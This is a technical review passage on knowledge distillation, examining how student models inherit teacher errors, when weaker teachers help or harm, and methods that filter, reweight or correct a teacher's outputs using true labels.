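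Matching the teacher's internal activations instead of its outputs did not avoid the problem either. The effect was stronger when the NanoGPT student matched the fifth of the teacher's six blocks than when it matched the fourth. The comparison with the control needs some caution, because the control's figures are identical to those of the half-width control from another experiment. Against the full-width control, overall agreement would rise by only about half a point for the fourth block, but still by about 4 points for the fifth.

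### A planted error

Planting a deliberate error in the teacher's training text gives more direct evidence of copying. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced "the" with "tha" in the Shakespeare text, trained a NanoGPT teacher on the result, and distilled it into students whose labels came from the original text. They gave each model ordinary passages containing "th" and counted its continuations. The counts below are for the first of three teachers, and those for the students and controls are averages over ten runs.

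| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control, labels alone | 106 | 665 |
| Control, uniform target, α = 0.9 | 127 | 826 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

At α = 0.9, the student wrote "tha" nearly as often as the teacher did. At α = 0.1, it wrote "tha" no more often than the control did. This roughly matches the standard loss, under which the student should switch to copying a confident mistake when α is just above 0.5.

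The control's 106 completions are surprising, because Mason-Williams and colleagues state that "tha" never occurs in the original text, and a model trained only on that text should almost never write it. They do not explain the count, but "tha" is probably missing only as a separate word. The models write one character at a time, and Shakespeare's text is full of words such as "that" and "than", which begin with those letters.

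The teacher's own 285 completions of "the" support this reading. The paper describes replacing every occurrence of the three letters, which would mean the teacher never saw them together. If the researchers replaced only the whole word, "they", "them" and "then" would have remained in its training text.

If so, about 106 of the "tha" completions are ordinary English and should not count as copied. The teacher wrote 348 more "tha" completions than the control, and the student wrote 330 more than the control, so the student reproduced about 95% of the planted excess. The same calculation gives 96% and 101% for the other two teachers.

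The planted error barely lowered the teacher's overall accuracy on the original text, which was 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for a normal teacher, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss it. But the error was easy to copy because "the" is very common, so the teacher's preference for "tha" appeared many times in the student's training. The experiment shows that a specific error can pass almost completely to a student. It does not show that errors pass more readily than correct answers, because the researchers did not plant an equally common correct habit for comparison. It also did not test whether a trait can pass through unrelated data.

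### How much room agreement has to rise

A simpler possible reason why agreement rises more on errors is that it has more room to rise there. Control students already agree with the teacher on most of its correct answers, because those are often the easy examples. They agree less often on its errors, where they may be right or make a different mistake.

In this invented example, a teacher is right on 800 of 1,000 test examples and wrong on the other 200. In each group, the distilled student has one-fifth fewer disagreements with the teacher than the control does.

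| | Teacher right (800) | Teacher wrong (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Control agrees | 760 (95%) | 100 (50%) |
| Student agrees | 768 (96%) | 120 (60%) |
| Disagreements removed | 8 of 40 | 20 of 100 |
| Rise in agreement | 1 point | 10 points |

The rise is ten times as large on the teacher's errors, even though the student moved toward the teacher by the same proportion in both groups. The student's overall accuracy need not differ from the control's. If the control gave the right answer on 40 of the 200 examples the teacher got wrong, and the student on 32, both are right on 800 examples overall.

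The published totals for TinyImageNet show that this objection could matter in practice. One teacher trained on distorted pictures was right on 63.9% of the test set and its label-only control on 64.0%, and the two disagreed on 19.6%. Any picture that only one of them gets right is a disagreement, so both must be right on at least:

(63.9 + 64.0 − 19.6) / 2 = 54.2% of pictures

Both models were right on at least 54.2% of the pictures. That is 85% of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement on those could rise by at most 15 points. The models agreed on 80.4% of all pictures, so they made the same mistake on at most 26.2%, or 73% of the teacher's errors. Agreement on errors therefore had room to rise by at least 27 points.

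Distillation removed about 31% of all disagreements between this control and the teacher. If the control agreed with the teacher on about 91% of its correct answers and 61% of its errors, removing 31% of the disagreements in each group would raise agreement by about 12 points on errors and less than 3 on correct answers. The limits above allow such a split, so the whole asymmetry could arise because agreement started lower on errors and had more room to rise. They also allow splits in which errors do pass more readily than correct answers.

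*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation* plots differences from the control, which are not enough to decide between these explanations. If the plots also showed the control's agreement in each group, readers could decide by calculating what proportion of the disagreements distillation removed.

The objection applies to the claim that errors pass disproportionately, but the distilled students still repeated more of their teachers' errors than the controls did, which is evidence of copying.

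### Copying errors while becoming more accurate

A student can copy errors and still make fewer errors in total. In the ImageNet experiment, the student was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the teacher was a larger network that was right on 80.9% of test pictures. The student's accuracy was 68.0% with labels alone and 70.3% with distillation at α = 0.9. Distillation also made the student agree more with the teacher, and agreement rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. Distillation evidently corrected more of the student's mistakes than it added. However, the average test loss rose from 1.31 to 1.83, so the student's probabilities got worse by that measure even though its top answers improved. This experiment used only one teacher.

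The real teacher was useful here, because the best uniform-target control reached only 68.4%. On TinyImageNet, students of the teacher trained on distorted pictures were 64.2% accurate at α = 0.9, but the uniform-target control reached 65.7% at α = 0.5. A developer could have had a more accurate model there without exposing it to the teacher's errors. A uniform target was usually better in the smaller image and audio experiments too, but not for NanoGPT.

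*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) counts the errors that distillation adds and removes. The models classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, as top-quark jets or ordinary background jets. The researchers distilled each of six teachers into each of five types of student, at α = 0.7 and temperature 2, and compared these students with others trained on labels alone.

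In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms, which are background jets that the teacher accepted as top-quark jets. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. Mason-Williams and colleagues lack this comparison between teachers because their controls have no real teacher. The comparison indicates that students pick up their own teacher's mistakes in particular, beyond any that learning from an imperfect teacher might encourage in general.

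Distillation nevertheless removed many more false alarms than it added. The students raised far fewer false alarms on background jets that the teacher classified correctly and somewhat more on those it misclassified, but the increase was always smaller than the decrease. This result is less open to the objection about room because it is based on numbers of mistakes, not rates within groups of different sizes.

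The exception was among genuine top-quark jets, which the researchers sorted by the probability the teacher gave to the right answer. In the lowest tenth, the teacher misclassified about half as background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on these jets, and distillation moved students' predictions toward the teacher's mistakes. Ignoring the teacher on these jets could improve the student, but identifying them this way requires the true labels.

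### Losses that the average hides

If a teacher's errors are concentrated in a few classes or groups of people, its student can get worse on those while improving on average. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found this on ImageNet in *Teacher's pet*. When a 34-layer network taught another with the same architecture, the student's average accuracy was 0.4 points higher than with training on labels alone, but accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. They chose the ten worst classes separately for each model, so the drop does not show that the same ten classes all got worse.

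A test with a fixed set of classes gives clearer evidence. The researchers removed pictures from CIFAR-100 until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation then raised overall accuracy by about 1 point but lowered accuracy on the ten rarest classes by about 2 points. With the original, balanced dataset, distillation had raised accuracy by 3.3 points even on the worst class.

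Distillation did not always harm rare classes, though. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with only ten classes, accuracy on the worst class rose by 4.4 points. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a model can learn some classes well even from a few examples.

To trace the cause, the researchers sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's test accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave more probability to some wrong class than to the true one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups, which suggests that it both inherited and amplified the teacher's confident errors. The teacher had the same architecture as the student but had learned from labels, so it also served as a rough control. But the pattern is only an association, because the researchers did not change the teacher's errors in those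 classes to see whether the student's errors changed too.

Distillation can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, distillation from a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Later work confirms that the effects are uneven, although not always harmful. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared distilled students with their teachers and with undistilled students. It found statistically significant differences in accuracy for up to 41% of classes, even on balanced datasets. In separate tests, raising the temperature improved two common measures of fairness between groups, and at high temperatures the student sometimes scored better than its teacher on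 these measures. This is compatible with the NanoGPT results, in which higher temperatures weakened the copying of errors, but neither fairness measure counts copied errors directly.

Using several teachers does not reliably prevent a student from copying errors. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) examines cases where a model relies on a misleading cue, such as identifying a bird by its background. It finds that existing methods for distilling from an ensemble do not effectively close the student's accuracy gaps between groups. If all the teachers rely on the same cue, averaging them does not remove the error.

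## Comparisons of weaker and stronger teachers

A weaker teacher can still improve a stronger student, because it may be right on some examples that the student would get wrong, but it can also make the student worse. Experiments that vary the teacher's strength show roughly when each happens, if they include a control student.

### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, made this comparison for language models. They trained teachers of four sizes, from 0.7 billion (0.7B) to 8B parameters, on six amounts of text, from 10B to 300B tokens. Each of the 24 teachers then taught a 1.7B student on 50B tokens of educational web text, with the actual next token as the label at each position. For each teacher, Lu and Liu tried mixing weights (α) of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The control student had α = 0 and saw the same text in the same order.

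They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better) on unseen text from the training source (in-domain) and on 11 other collections, including news, code and court cases. They also averaged accuracy over 15 multiple-choice tests (downstream accuracy). The table gives the change relative to the control for some of the teachers, at the best α for each measure. A plus sign always means improvement.

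| Teacher | In-domain perplexity | Perplexity on other text | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B tokens | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B, 50B tokens | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B, 300B tokens | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 30B tokens | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
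| 8B, 300B tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The weakest teacher and the 1.7B teacher trained on 10B tokens worsened every measure, even at α = 0.2, the smallest nonzero teacher weight tested. Each of the other 22 teachers improved at least one measure. The 0.7B teacher trained on 30B tokens raised downstream accuracy by 1.3%, even though it was smaller than the student and had been trained on less text.

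The 1.3% gain is relative to the control's accuracy of 40.1%, so it is only about half a percentage point. Some or all of it could be luck. Lu and Liu trained two 3.8B models without distillation on 50B tokens, using different random seeds, one as a teacher and one as a control. Their accuracies were 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. Using the same text order for student and control should remove some of this noise, but probably not all.

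Perplexity varies less between seeds, so it is better evidence that a weaker teacher can help. A 0.7B teacher trained on as much text as the student improved the student's perplexity on other text by 1.6%, and a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved it by 3.5%.

The researchers picked the best α separately for each measure, so one row of the table can combine results from three different students. Taking the best of six results also favours results that were good by chance. When the researchers chose a single α per teacher for all measures, the figures for the weakest teachers hardly changed, but some of the differences between strong teachers shrank.

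### How much weight a weak teacher can have

The best α was lower for weaker teachers. For in-domain perplexity, it was 0.2 for every 0.7B teacher. For the 8B teachers, it rose from 0.2 after 10B tokens of training to 0.8 after 50B or more.

The damage was much greater at α = 1, where the student learned from the teacher alone. The weakest teacher raised the student's in-domain perplexity by 69%, from 12.2 to about 20.5. This was close to the teacher's own perplexity of 21.2, as expected from the mathematics of the loss when there are no labels. Even the teacher identical to the student raised in-domain perplexity by 5.9% at α = 1, although it lowered perplexity by 1.0% at α = 0.4.

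Lu and Liu did not test any weight α between 0 and 0.2. The harm has to disappear as α approaches zero, so even the weakest teacher might be harmless, or slightly useful, at a weight such as 0.05.

Larger students could lose more from weaker teachers. In another set of runs, where all teachers and students trained on 50B tokens, an 8B student lost in-domain fit under every smaller teacher at α = 0.2: 3.2% with the 0.7B teacher, 1.9% with the 1.7B teacher and 0.6% with the 3.8B teacher. The same three teachers improved its perplexity on other text by 1.4%, 3.4% and 4.8%, respectively. Testing only on text like the training data would have made these teachers appear harmful.

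This split also appeared in a longer run, in which the researchers trained the 1.7B student and its teachers on 300B tokens each. They used only α = 0.2, which avoided the problem of choosing α afterwards. The 0.7B teacher made the student's in-domain perplexity 0.8% worse but improved its perplexity on other text by 2.4%.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Among the teachers trained on 300B tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's downstream accuracy most, by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for the 3.8B teacher and 2.8% for the 8B teacher. But with a single α for all measures, the gains were 3.2% for the same-size teacher and 2.8% for both larger ones, which is too close to rank them. There is slightly better evidence that more training can make a large teacher less useful. The 8B teacher raised the student's downstream accuracy by 4.3% after 30B tokens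 of training but by only 2.8% after 300B, although its own accuracy had improved from 42.7% to 46.6%. Its benefit to the student's perplexity on other text was greatest after 100B tokens.

Researchers call this the capacity gap. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found it in image classifiers when they distilled three teachers into a ResNet18 on ImageNet. The last column of the table is for students that trained with the teacher at first and then on the labels alone.

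| Teacher | Teacher error | Student error, teacher used throughout | Student error, teacher dropped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

All three teachers made the student worse when used throughout training, and the most accurate one hurt it most. All three helped when dropped early, but the most accurate one still helped least.

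Cho and Hariharan concluded that the student was too small to match a large teacher. On CIFAR-10, students disagreed with the widest teachers more often than with the narrowest, on both test and training pictures in most cases. A small student may also be unable to minimize both terms of the loss, so late in training it matches the teacher more closely and the labels less closely. Stopping the teacher's training early helped a little. When a ResNet50 teacher was trained for only 35 epochs (passes through the data), its error was 27.01%, but its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%.

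An intermediate model did not close the gap in their tests. On CIFAR-10, a small network had an error of 7.98% when it learned directly from a large teacher, and 8.04% when it learned from a medium-sized model that the large teacher had taught. Its error was lower, at 7.61%, when the medium-sized model had trained on the labels instead. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) notes that others have proposed intermediate models, or teacher assistants, as a remedy. It also argues that a student can get better at imitating its teacher without getting better at the task.

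Later experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that distillation can help a ResNet-18 on ImageNet even when the teacher is used throughout training. A much more accurate teacher raised the student's accuracy by 2.3 points. But the capacity gap also occurs in language models, where *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes that the best teacher size is a fixed multiple of the student's, about 2.5 times.

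For a 1.7B student, that rule gives a teacher of about 4.3B. Lu and Liu's results fit it only loosely. Among teachers trained on 50B tokens, the 3.8B one gave slightly better downstream accuracy than the 8B one but worse perplexity of both kinds. The best teacher size also depended on how long the teacher had trained, but the rule is based only on size.

It is still unclear why larger teachers can be less useful to a student. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that larger teachers give the wrong classes probabilities that are closer together, although teachers of different sizes broadly agree on which classes are similar. Increasing the differences between these probabilities made larger teachers more useful. If the small differences are the main cause, the student's size matters less than the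 form of the teacher's output.

Neither explanation requires the larger teacher to make more errors, so a filter that removes only the teacher's mistakes would do little about the capacity gap.

### Help from a teacher that is nearly always wrong

A student can benefit even from a barely trained teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) stopped training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 after one epoch, when its accuracy was only 15.48%. As a teacher, it still raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18, with an accuracy of 75.87%, raised it to 71.05%, so the barely trained teacher gave about 85% of the same gain.

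Yuan and colleagues also reversed the usual roles. When the weaker MobileNetV2 taught the ResNet18, the latter's accuracy rose from 75.87% to 77.28%.

Their explanation is that distillation works partly like label smoothing. At a high temperature, the teacher's output is nearly uniform whatever its top answer is, so the student gets very little information about the teacher's mistakes. This agrees with the experiments in which a uniform target often did as well as a real teacher.

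Lu and Liu argue that language models are different. In their experiments, distillation improved perplexity by about 4–12% on the tokens the control student was most uncertain about, and by at most about 1% on the easiest. They calculate that label smoothing should do the opposite and help most where the model is overconfident. They did not train a student with label smoothing, so they are comparing a measured effect with a calculated one. Both accounts could also be right in their own settings, because Lu and Liu left the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, which preserves much more of what is specific to each teacher.

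### Where a language model gains and loses

Lu and Liu also looked at which token predictions got better or worse. They counted a prediction as correct if the true next token was among the model's ten most probable. The ranges cover teachers of different sizes.

| Who was right | Share of tokens | Change in the student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and control | about 68% | about 0% |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
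| Control only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

Distillation did a lot of damage on the few tokens where the teacher was wrong and the control was right. Stronger teachers helped more partly because they were right more often where the control was wrong. The 8B teacher was right and the control wrong on 4.9% of tokens, compared with 2.3% for the smallest teacher.

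This comparison probably overstates the damage. Lu and Liu selected these tokens because the control did well on them, and some of that was chance. Another model trained without a teacher would probably also do worse than the control on tokens chosen this way. The same selection inflates the gains on tokens that only the teacher got right. A second control student with a different random seed would show how much of each change comes from the teacher.

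Still, the pattern suggests why using one α for the whole text is a poor compromise. Lowering it limits the damage on one small group of tokens but also reduces the benefit on another. A rule that selected individual tokens could in principle avoid this tradeoff.

### Dividing the examples between teacher and student

A fully trained student can lose what it has learned when it starts to imitate another model. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, using image classifiers from a public library, all trained on ImageNet.

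One study first compared 466 pairs of models to find out what a weaker teacher could add. Even when the teacher was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the student, about 2% of all the test pictures were ones that the teacher got right and the student got wrong. With a randomly weighted network as the teacher, the figure was about 0.03%. The pictures that only the teacher got right tended to belong to a few related classes, especially when the teacher was weak.

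Pictures that only the student gets right far outnumber those that only this teacher gets right. Suppose the student's accuracy is 82% and the teacher's is 62%, and only the teacher is right on 2% of pictures. Both are then right on 60%, and only the student is right on 22%. Copying the teacher would do harm on 11 pictures for every one on which it would help.

Plain distillation improved the student in only 32.5% of 400 teacher-student pairings that used a tenth of the ImageNet training data. Adding the labels to the loss raised the typical success rate to slightly above 40%.

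Roth and colleagues then divided the training pictures between the teacher and a frozen copy of the original student. For each picture, they compared the probabilities that these two models gave to the true class. The student learned from whichever model gave the higher one:

target = teacher, if p_teacher(true class) > p_frozen student(true class); otherwise the frozen student

If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy of the student gives it 0.4, the student trains on the teacher's full distribution. If the probabilities are reversed, the student trains to keep its original answer. This form of selective transfer replaces the teacher's signal on those pictures instead of just dropping it, so the student still has a target that keeps its answers from drifting.

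The success rate rose to 92.5%. Keeping the student's weights close to their original values, without dividing the pictures, gave 80% but limited what the student could learn from stronger teachers.

Any improvement in the student counts as a success here. In tests on all of ImageNet, eight students each learned from four teachers separately. Plain distillation changed each student's accuracy, averaged over its teachers, by between −0.51 and +0.33 points. Dividing the data raised this average for all eight students, by between 0.15 and 0.65 points. One student that was already 84.57% accurate gained 0.26 points from a teacher almost five points weaker. The improvements were reliable but much smaller than the 2% of pictures on which a weak teacher could in theory help.

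The students' gains seem to come from what the teacher added. In the 400 pairings, students improved most reliably in the classes where the teacher could add the most. When students learned from three teachers in turn, their average gain was 59% larger than when they learned from the best one alone, but one student, whose gain rose from 0.26 to 0.65 points, contributed the most to that average.

The rule needs labels, but Roth and colleagues also tried a version that works without them by following whichever model is more confident. It worked about as well on average and clearly better for two students, for reasons that are not obvious. In a check, this version followed the teacher on 72% of the pictures that only the teacher got right and on 9% of those that only the student got right.

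Those rates might not be good enough for a much weaker teacher. In the invented example above, following the teacher would help the student on 1.4% of pictures and harm it on 2.0%. A teacher that is confidently wrong about some kinds of pictures could do worse, because its confidence would lead the student to follow it on those pictures.

### Weak labels for strong language models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied weak teachers as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on true labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling.

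Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

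The students nearly always did better than their teachers, and the theory that students correct errors from neighbouring examples helps explain why. But a student can do better than its teacher and still be made worse by the training. On the chess puzzles, some large models trained by much weaker teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

The students also copied errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some of the teachers' mistakes. If a teacher is right on 60% of examples and its student agrees with it on 70%, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

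Larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied fewer of these errors, whereas wider NanoGPT students copied more. Prior training may explain the difference. The NanoGPT students learned the task from scratch, while the larger students could draw on what they had learned before seeing the teacher's labels.

### Reinforcing the student's own answers

To make use of that prior learning, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the combined loss as:

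L = (1 − γ) · CE(teacher's label, student) + γ · CE(student's own top answer, student)

The second term rewards the student for assigning higher probability to the answer it already favors. Its weight, γ, starts at zero and grows during training. For yes-or-no questions, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a threshold to turn the student's probability into a definite answer.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", the teacher gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.8. The teacher's label alone would pull the student toward 0.3. The method instead treats the student's own answer as a target of 1 and, with γ = 0.5, averages it with the teacher's label. The combined target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep its correct answer. If the right answer were "no", the same calculation would let the student keep its mistake even though the teacher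 was right. The method therefore depends on the student usually being right when the two disagree.

For the largest student and the smallest teacher, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing the student's agreement with the teacher's errors. It made smaller students slightly worse, and it helped little when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student. None of the methods Burns and colleagues tried worked in all their settings.

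A later paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), found only a slight improvement from the confidence loss with GPT-2 models, which are far smaller. It gave the second term a weight of only 0.2 because small batches of training examples made that term unstable. Reversing the roles of the two distributions in the cross-entropy worked consistently better.

### Switching a weak teacher off

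The teacher's errors did more harm the longer training went on. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have given a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. Finding that peak required true labels, which the method was supposed to do without.

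A developer who has labels can instead drop the teacher partway through and continue training on the labels. Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, add a distillation term from a weak teacher to the student's normal loss early in training. They remove the term permanently once the student has matched or beaten the teacher in two consecutive validation checks. Their aim is to train a strong student faster. Cho and Hariharan had also dropped the teacher early, but to protect a small student from a strong teacher.

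On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 normally took 19 epochs to reach 65% accuracy. In the best case, using a ResNet-18 as its teacher early in training cut this to four epochs, a 4.75-times speedup. The result depended heavily on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. With two other optimisers, the speedups were 2.86 and 1.62 times. These figures do not include training the teacher.

The teacher could also be too weak. With a much smaller network, MobileNetV3-S, as the teacher, the student took 37 epochs to reach the target instead of 19. An object detection test varied only how long the same teacher had trained. Without a teacher, the student needed ten epochs to reach a score of 20. It needed nine with a teacher that scored 12.8, six with one that scored 19.5, and nine with one that scored 26.2. The researchers suggest that a very weak teacher's output is too uncertain to be informative,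 while a very strong teacher's is too hard for the student to match early on.

In the image classification tests, the target accuracy was always below the teacher's own, so the speedup measures how much faster the student reaches a level the teacher has already passed. The student's best accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the best accuracy from normal training, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

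The rule for switching off the teacher uses average performance, so a student can pass its teacher overall while still doing worse on some classes, where more teaching might have helped. The student may also have picked up a blind spot from the teacher before the switch. Training on correct labels afterwards gives it a chance to unlearn such errors, but the researchers did not count how many of the teacher's mistakes remained.

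## Trials that filter or correct the teacher using known answers

When every training example has a true label, a developer can check which examples the teacher gets wrong and change what the student learns from them. Most papers compare such methods with plain distillation, which uses the standard loss with one mixing weight for all examples. But the methods often change several things at once, so a better student does not prove that handling the teacher's errors caused the improvement. The most useful comparisons are between students whose training differs only in how it treats those errors.

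### Dropping the teacher's errors

The simplest rule keeps the label term for every example and switches the teacher off wherever its top answer is wrong:

L = CE(label, student) + 1[teacher correct] · KL(teacher, student)

The bracket equals 1 if the teacher is right and 0 if it is wrong.

An early test suggested that a rule this strict can remove too much. In *Knowledge Distillation Meets Self-Supervision*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave the teacher a side task on CIFAR-100, which was to match a heavily distorted picture to its original in a batch. The teacher was right only about half the time, and the student learned to match its probabilities. The researchers sorted the teacher's wrong predictions by how low it had ranked the true original. They then passed on all the correct predictions and a varying share of the wrong ones, starting with the least wrong. The table shows the student's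 accuracy at classifying ordinary pictures for three teacher-student pairs.

| Wrong predictions kept | VGG13 → VGG8 | ResNet32×4 → ShuffleNetV2 | WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.19% | 77.65% | 75.27% |
| Least wrong 50% | 74.76% | 77.96% | 75.97% |
| Least wrong 75% | 75.01% | 78.61% | 75.63% |
| All | 74.77% | 77.97% | 75.53% |

Dropping every wrong prediction gave the worst student in all three teacher-student pairs. Dropping only the worst quarter of the wrong predictions gave gains of 0.24, 0.64 and 0.10 points over keeping them all. Xu and colleagues chose to keep 75% after seeing these results, so the gains may slightly overstate the rule's benefit. They applied the filter to the matching task, not to the teacher's class predictions. Removing every error on the matching task discarded about half of the teacher's signal, which would rarely happen with a good classifier's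 class predictions.

When dropping part of the teacher's signal helps a student, the choice of which part to drop may matter little. In *Improve Knowledge Distillation via Label Revision and Data Selection*, Lan, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that a CIFAR-100 student reached 74.12% accuracy with plain distillation. When they switched the teacher off for a random 20% of the training pictures and used only the labels there, the student reached 74.70%. Choosing the 20% by influence score, an estimate of how much each picture affects the trained model, raised this to 74.81%, only 0.11 points more than random selection. Influence scores do not measure whether the teacher is right, so this experiment did not test a correctness filter, but a test of such a filter needs the same random control.

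### Weighting by correctness

*JetCoRD*, the method for classifying particle jets, multiplies each example's KL term by a reliability weight:

r = 1[teacher correct] · σ(5m)

Here m is the gap between the teacher's two highest logits, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.72 and its second choice 0.20. The gap is ln(0.72/0.20), or 1.28, and the weight is 0.998. If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.38, the gap is 0.05 and the weight is 0.56. An exact tie gives 0.5, the lowest weight a correct answer can get.

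The researchers tested the method on two teachers. One sorts simulated jets into three types with 73.93% accuracy, and the other sorts jets into ten types with 86.05% accuracy. Averaged over ten runs, the overall accuracy of every version of the method was within 0.013 points of plain distillation. Every version also included a term that pulls the student's internal representation of an example toward the average for its true class, and no run tested the weight without that term.

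The three-type teacher was wrong on 26% of test jets and had similar accuracy on the data used to train and tune the student, so the weight had plenty of errors to act on. The limit came from the student's input, because the student was a small correction layer that received the teacher's internal representation and output but not the jet itself. When the researchers trained new classifiers on that representation with true labels, the best ones reached 73.64% and 86.00% accuracy, no better than the teachers. The representation apparently contained nothing more that could correct the errors. The full method moved accuracy between types of jet, by up to 0.80 points in one direction and 0.75 in the other. A student that receives the raw data might gain more from the same weight.

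A gentler rule, Mentor-Critic Distillation, gives the teacher a large weight when it is correct and a smaller one when it is wrong. *Correctness-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Enhanced Student Learning* (Mishra, Mishra and Xiong, 2026) evaluated it on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MedMNIST, a collection of medical images. When the teacher is wrong, the student relies more on the label but still learns from the teacher which classes resemble each other. The mathematics of the standard loss suggests keeping the smaller weight below 0.5, because then no teacher error can change the top answer in the student's target.

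Mishra and colleagues prove that their method strictly generalises plain distillation. It uses separate weights for right and wrong predictions, and making the two weights equal gives the standard loss. On the data used to choose the weights, the best pair therefore does at least as well as the best single weight, but it could do worse on new data. The researchers also write that previous leading methods fail to account for a teacher that is wrong. That claim is too strong, because several methods from 2024 explicitly account for teacher errors.

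### Correcting the teacher's answer

Correction edits the teacher's output so that it agrees better with the label. Suppose a picture shows a cat, but the teacher gives "fox" 0.50, "dog" 0.30 and "cat" only 0.15. Four published rules would produce these targets:

| Target | cat (true) | fox | dog | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, uncorrected | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Swap | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
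| Label revision | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Bias rectification | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Top-2 correction | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The swap exchanges the probabilities of the true class and the teacher's top answer. Lan and colleagues' label revision instead mixes the teacher's output with the label:

revised target = β · teacher + (1 − β) · label

β = 0.8 / (1 + teacher's probability for its wrong answer − teacher's probability for the true answer)

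Without the 0.8, β would equal the switching point derived earlier for the standard loss, which is the largest mixing weight at which the true answer still ranks first. Label revision is therefore equivalent to giving each misclassified example its own mixing weight, 80% of that limit. In the example, β is 0.8/1.35, or 0.59.

Bias rectification comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Students Beyond The Teacher?*. It divides the combined probability s of the true class and the teacher's top answer between those two classes and leaves the others alone:

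new p(true) = s · (p(true) + 1) / (s + 1)

new p(wrong) = s · p(wrong) / (s + 1)

Zhang and colleagues state that the corrected prediction then agrees with the label, but this can fail when there are many classes. If the teacher gives 0.30 to its top answer, which is wrong, 0.29 to another wrong class and 0.02 to the true class, the rule raises the true class to only 0.25, and the second wrong class becomes the top answer with its unchanged 0.29.

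The rule in *Learning from imperfect teachers for low-resource acoustic generalization* changes much less. It applies only if the true class is missing from the teacher's k most probable answers, in which case it swaps the true class with the least probable of the k. In the example with k = 2, "cat" replaces "dog" in second place and "fox" stays first. So when k is 2 or more, the rule ensures that the true class is in the top k but never corrects the teacher's top answer.

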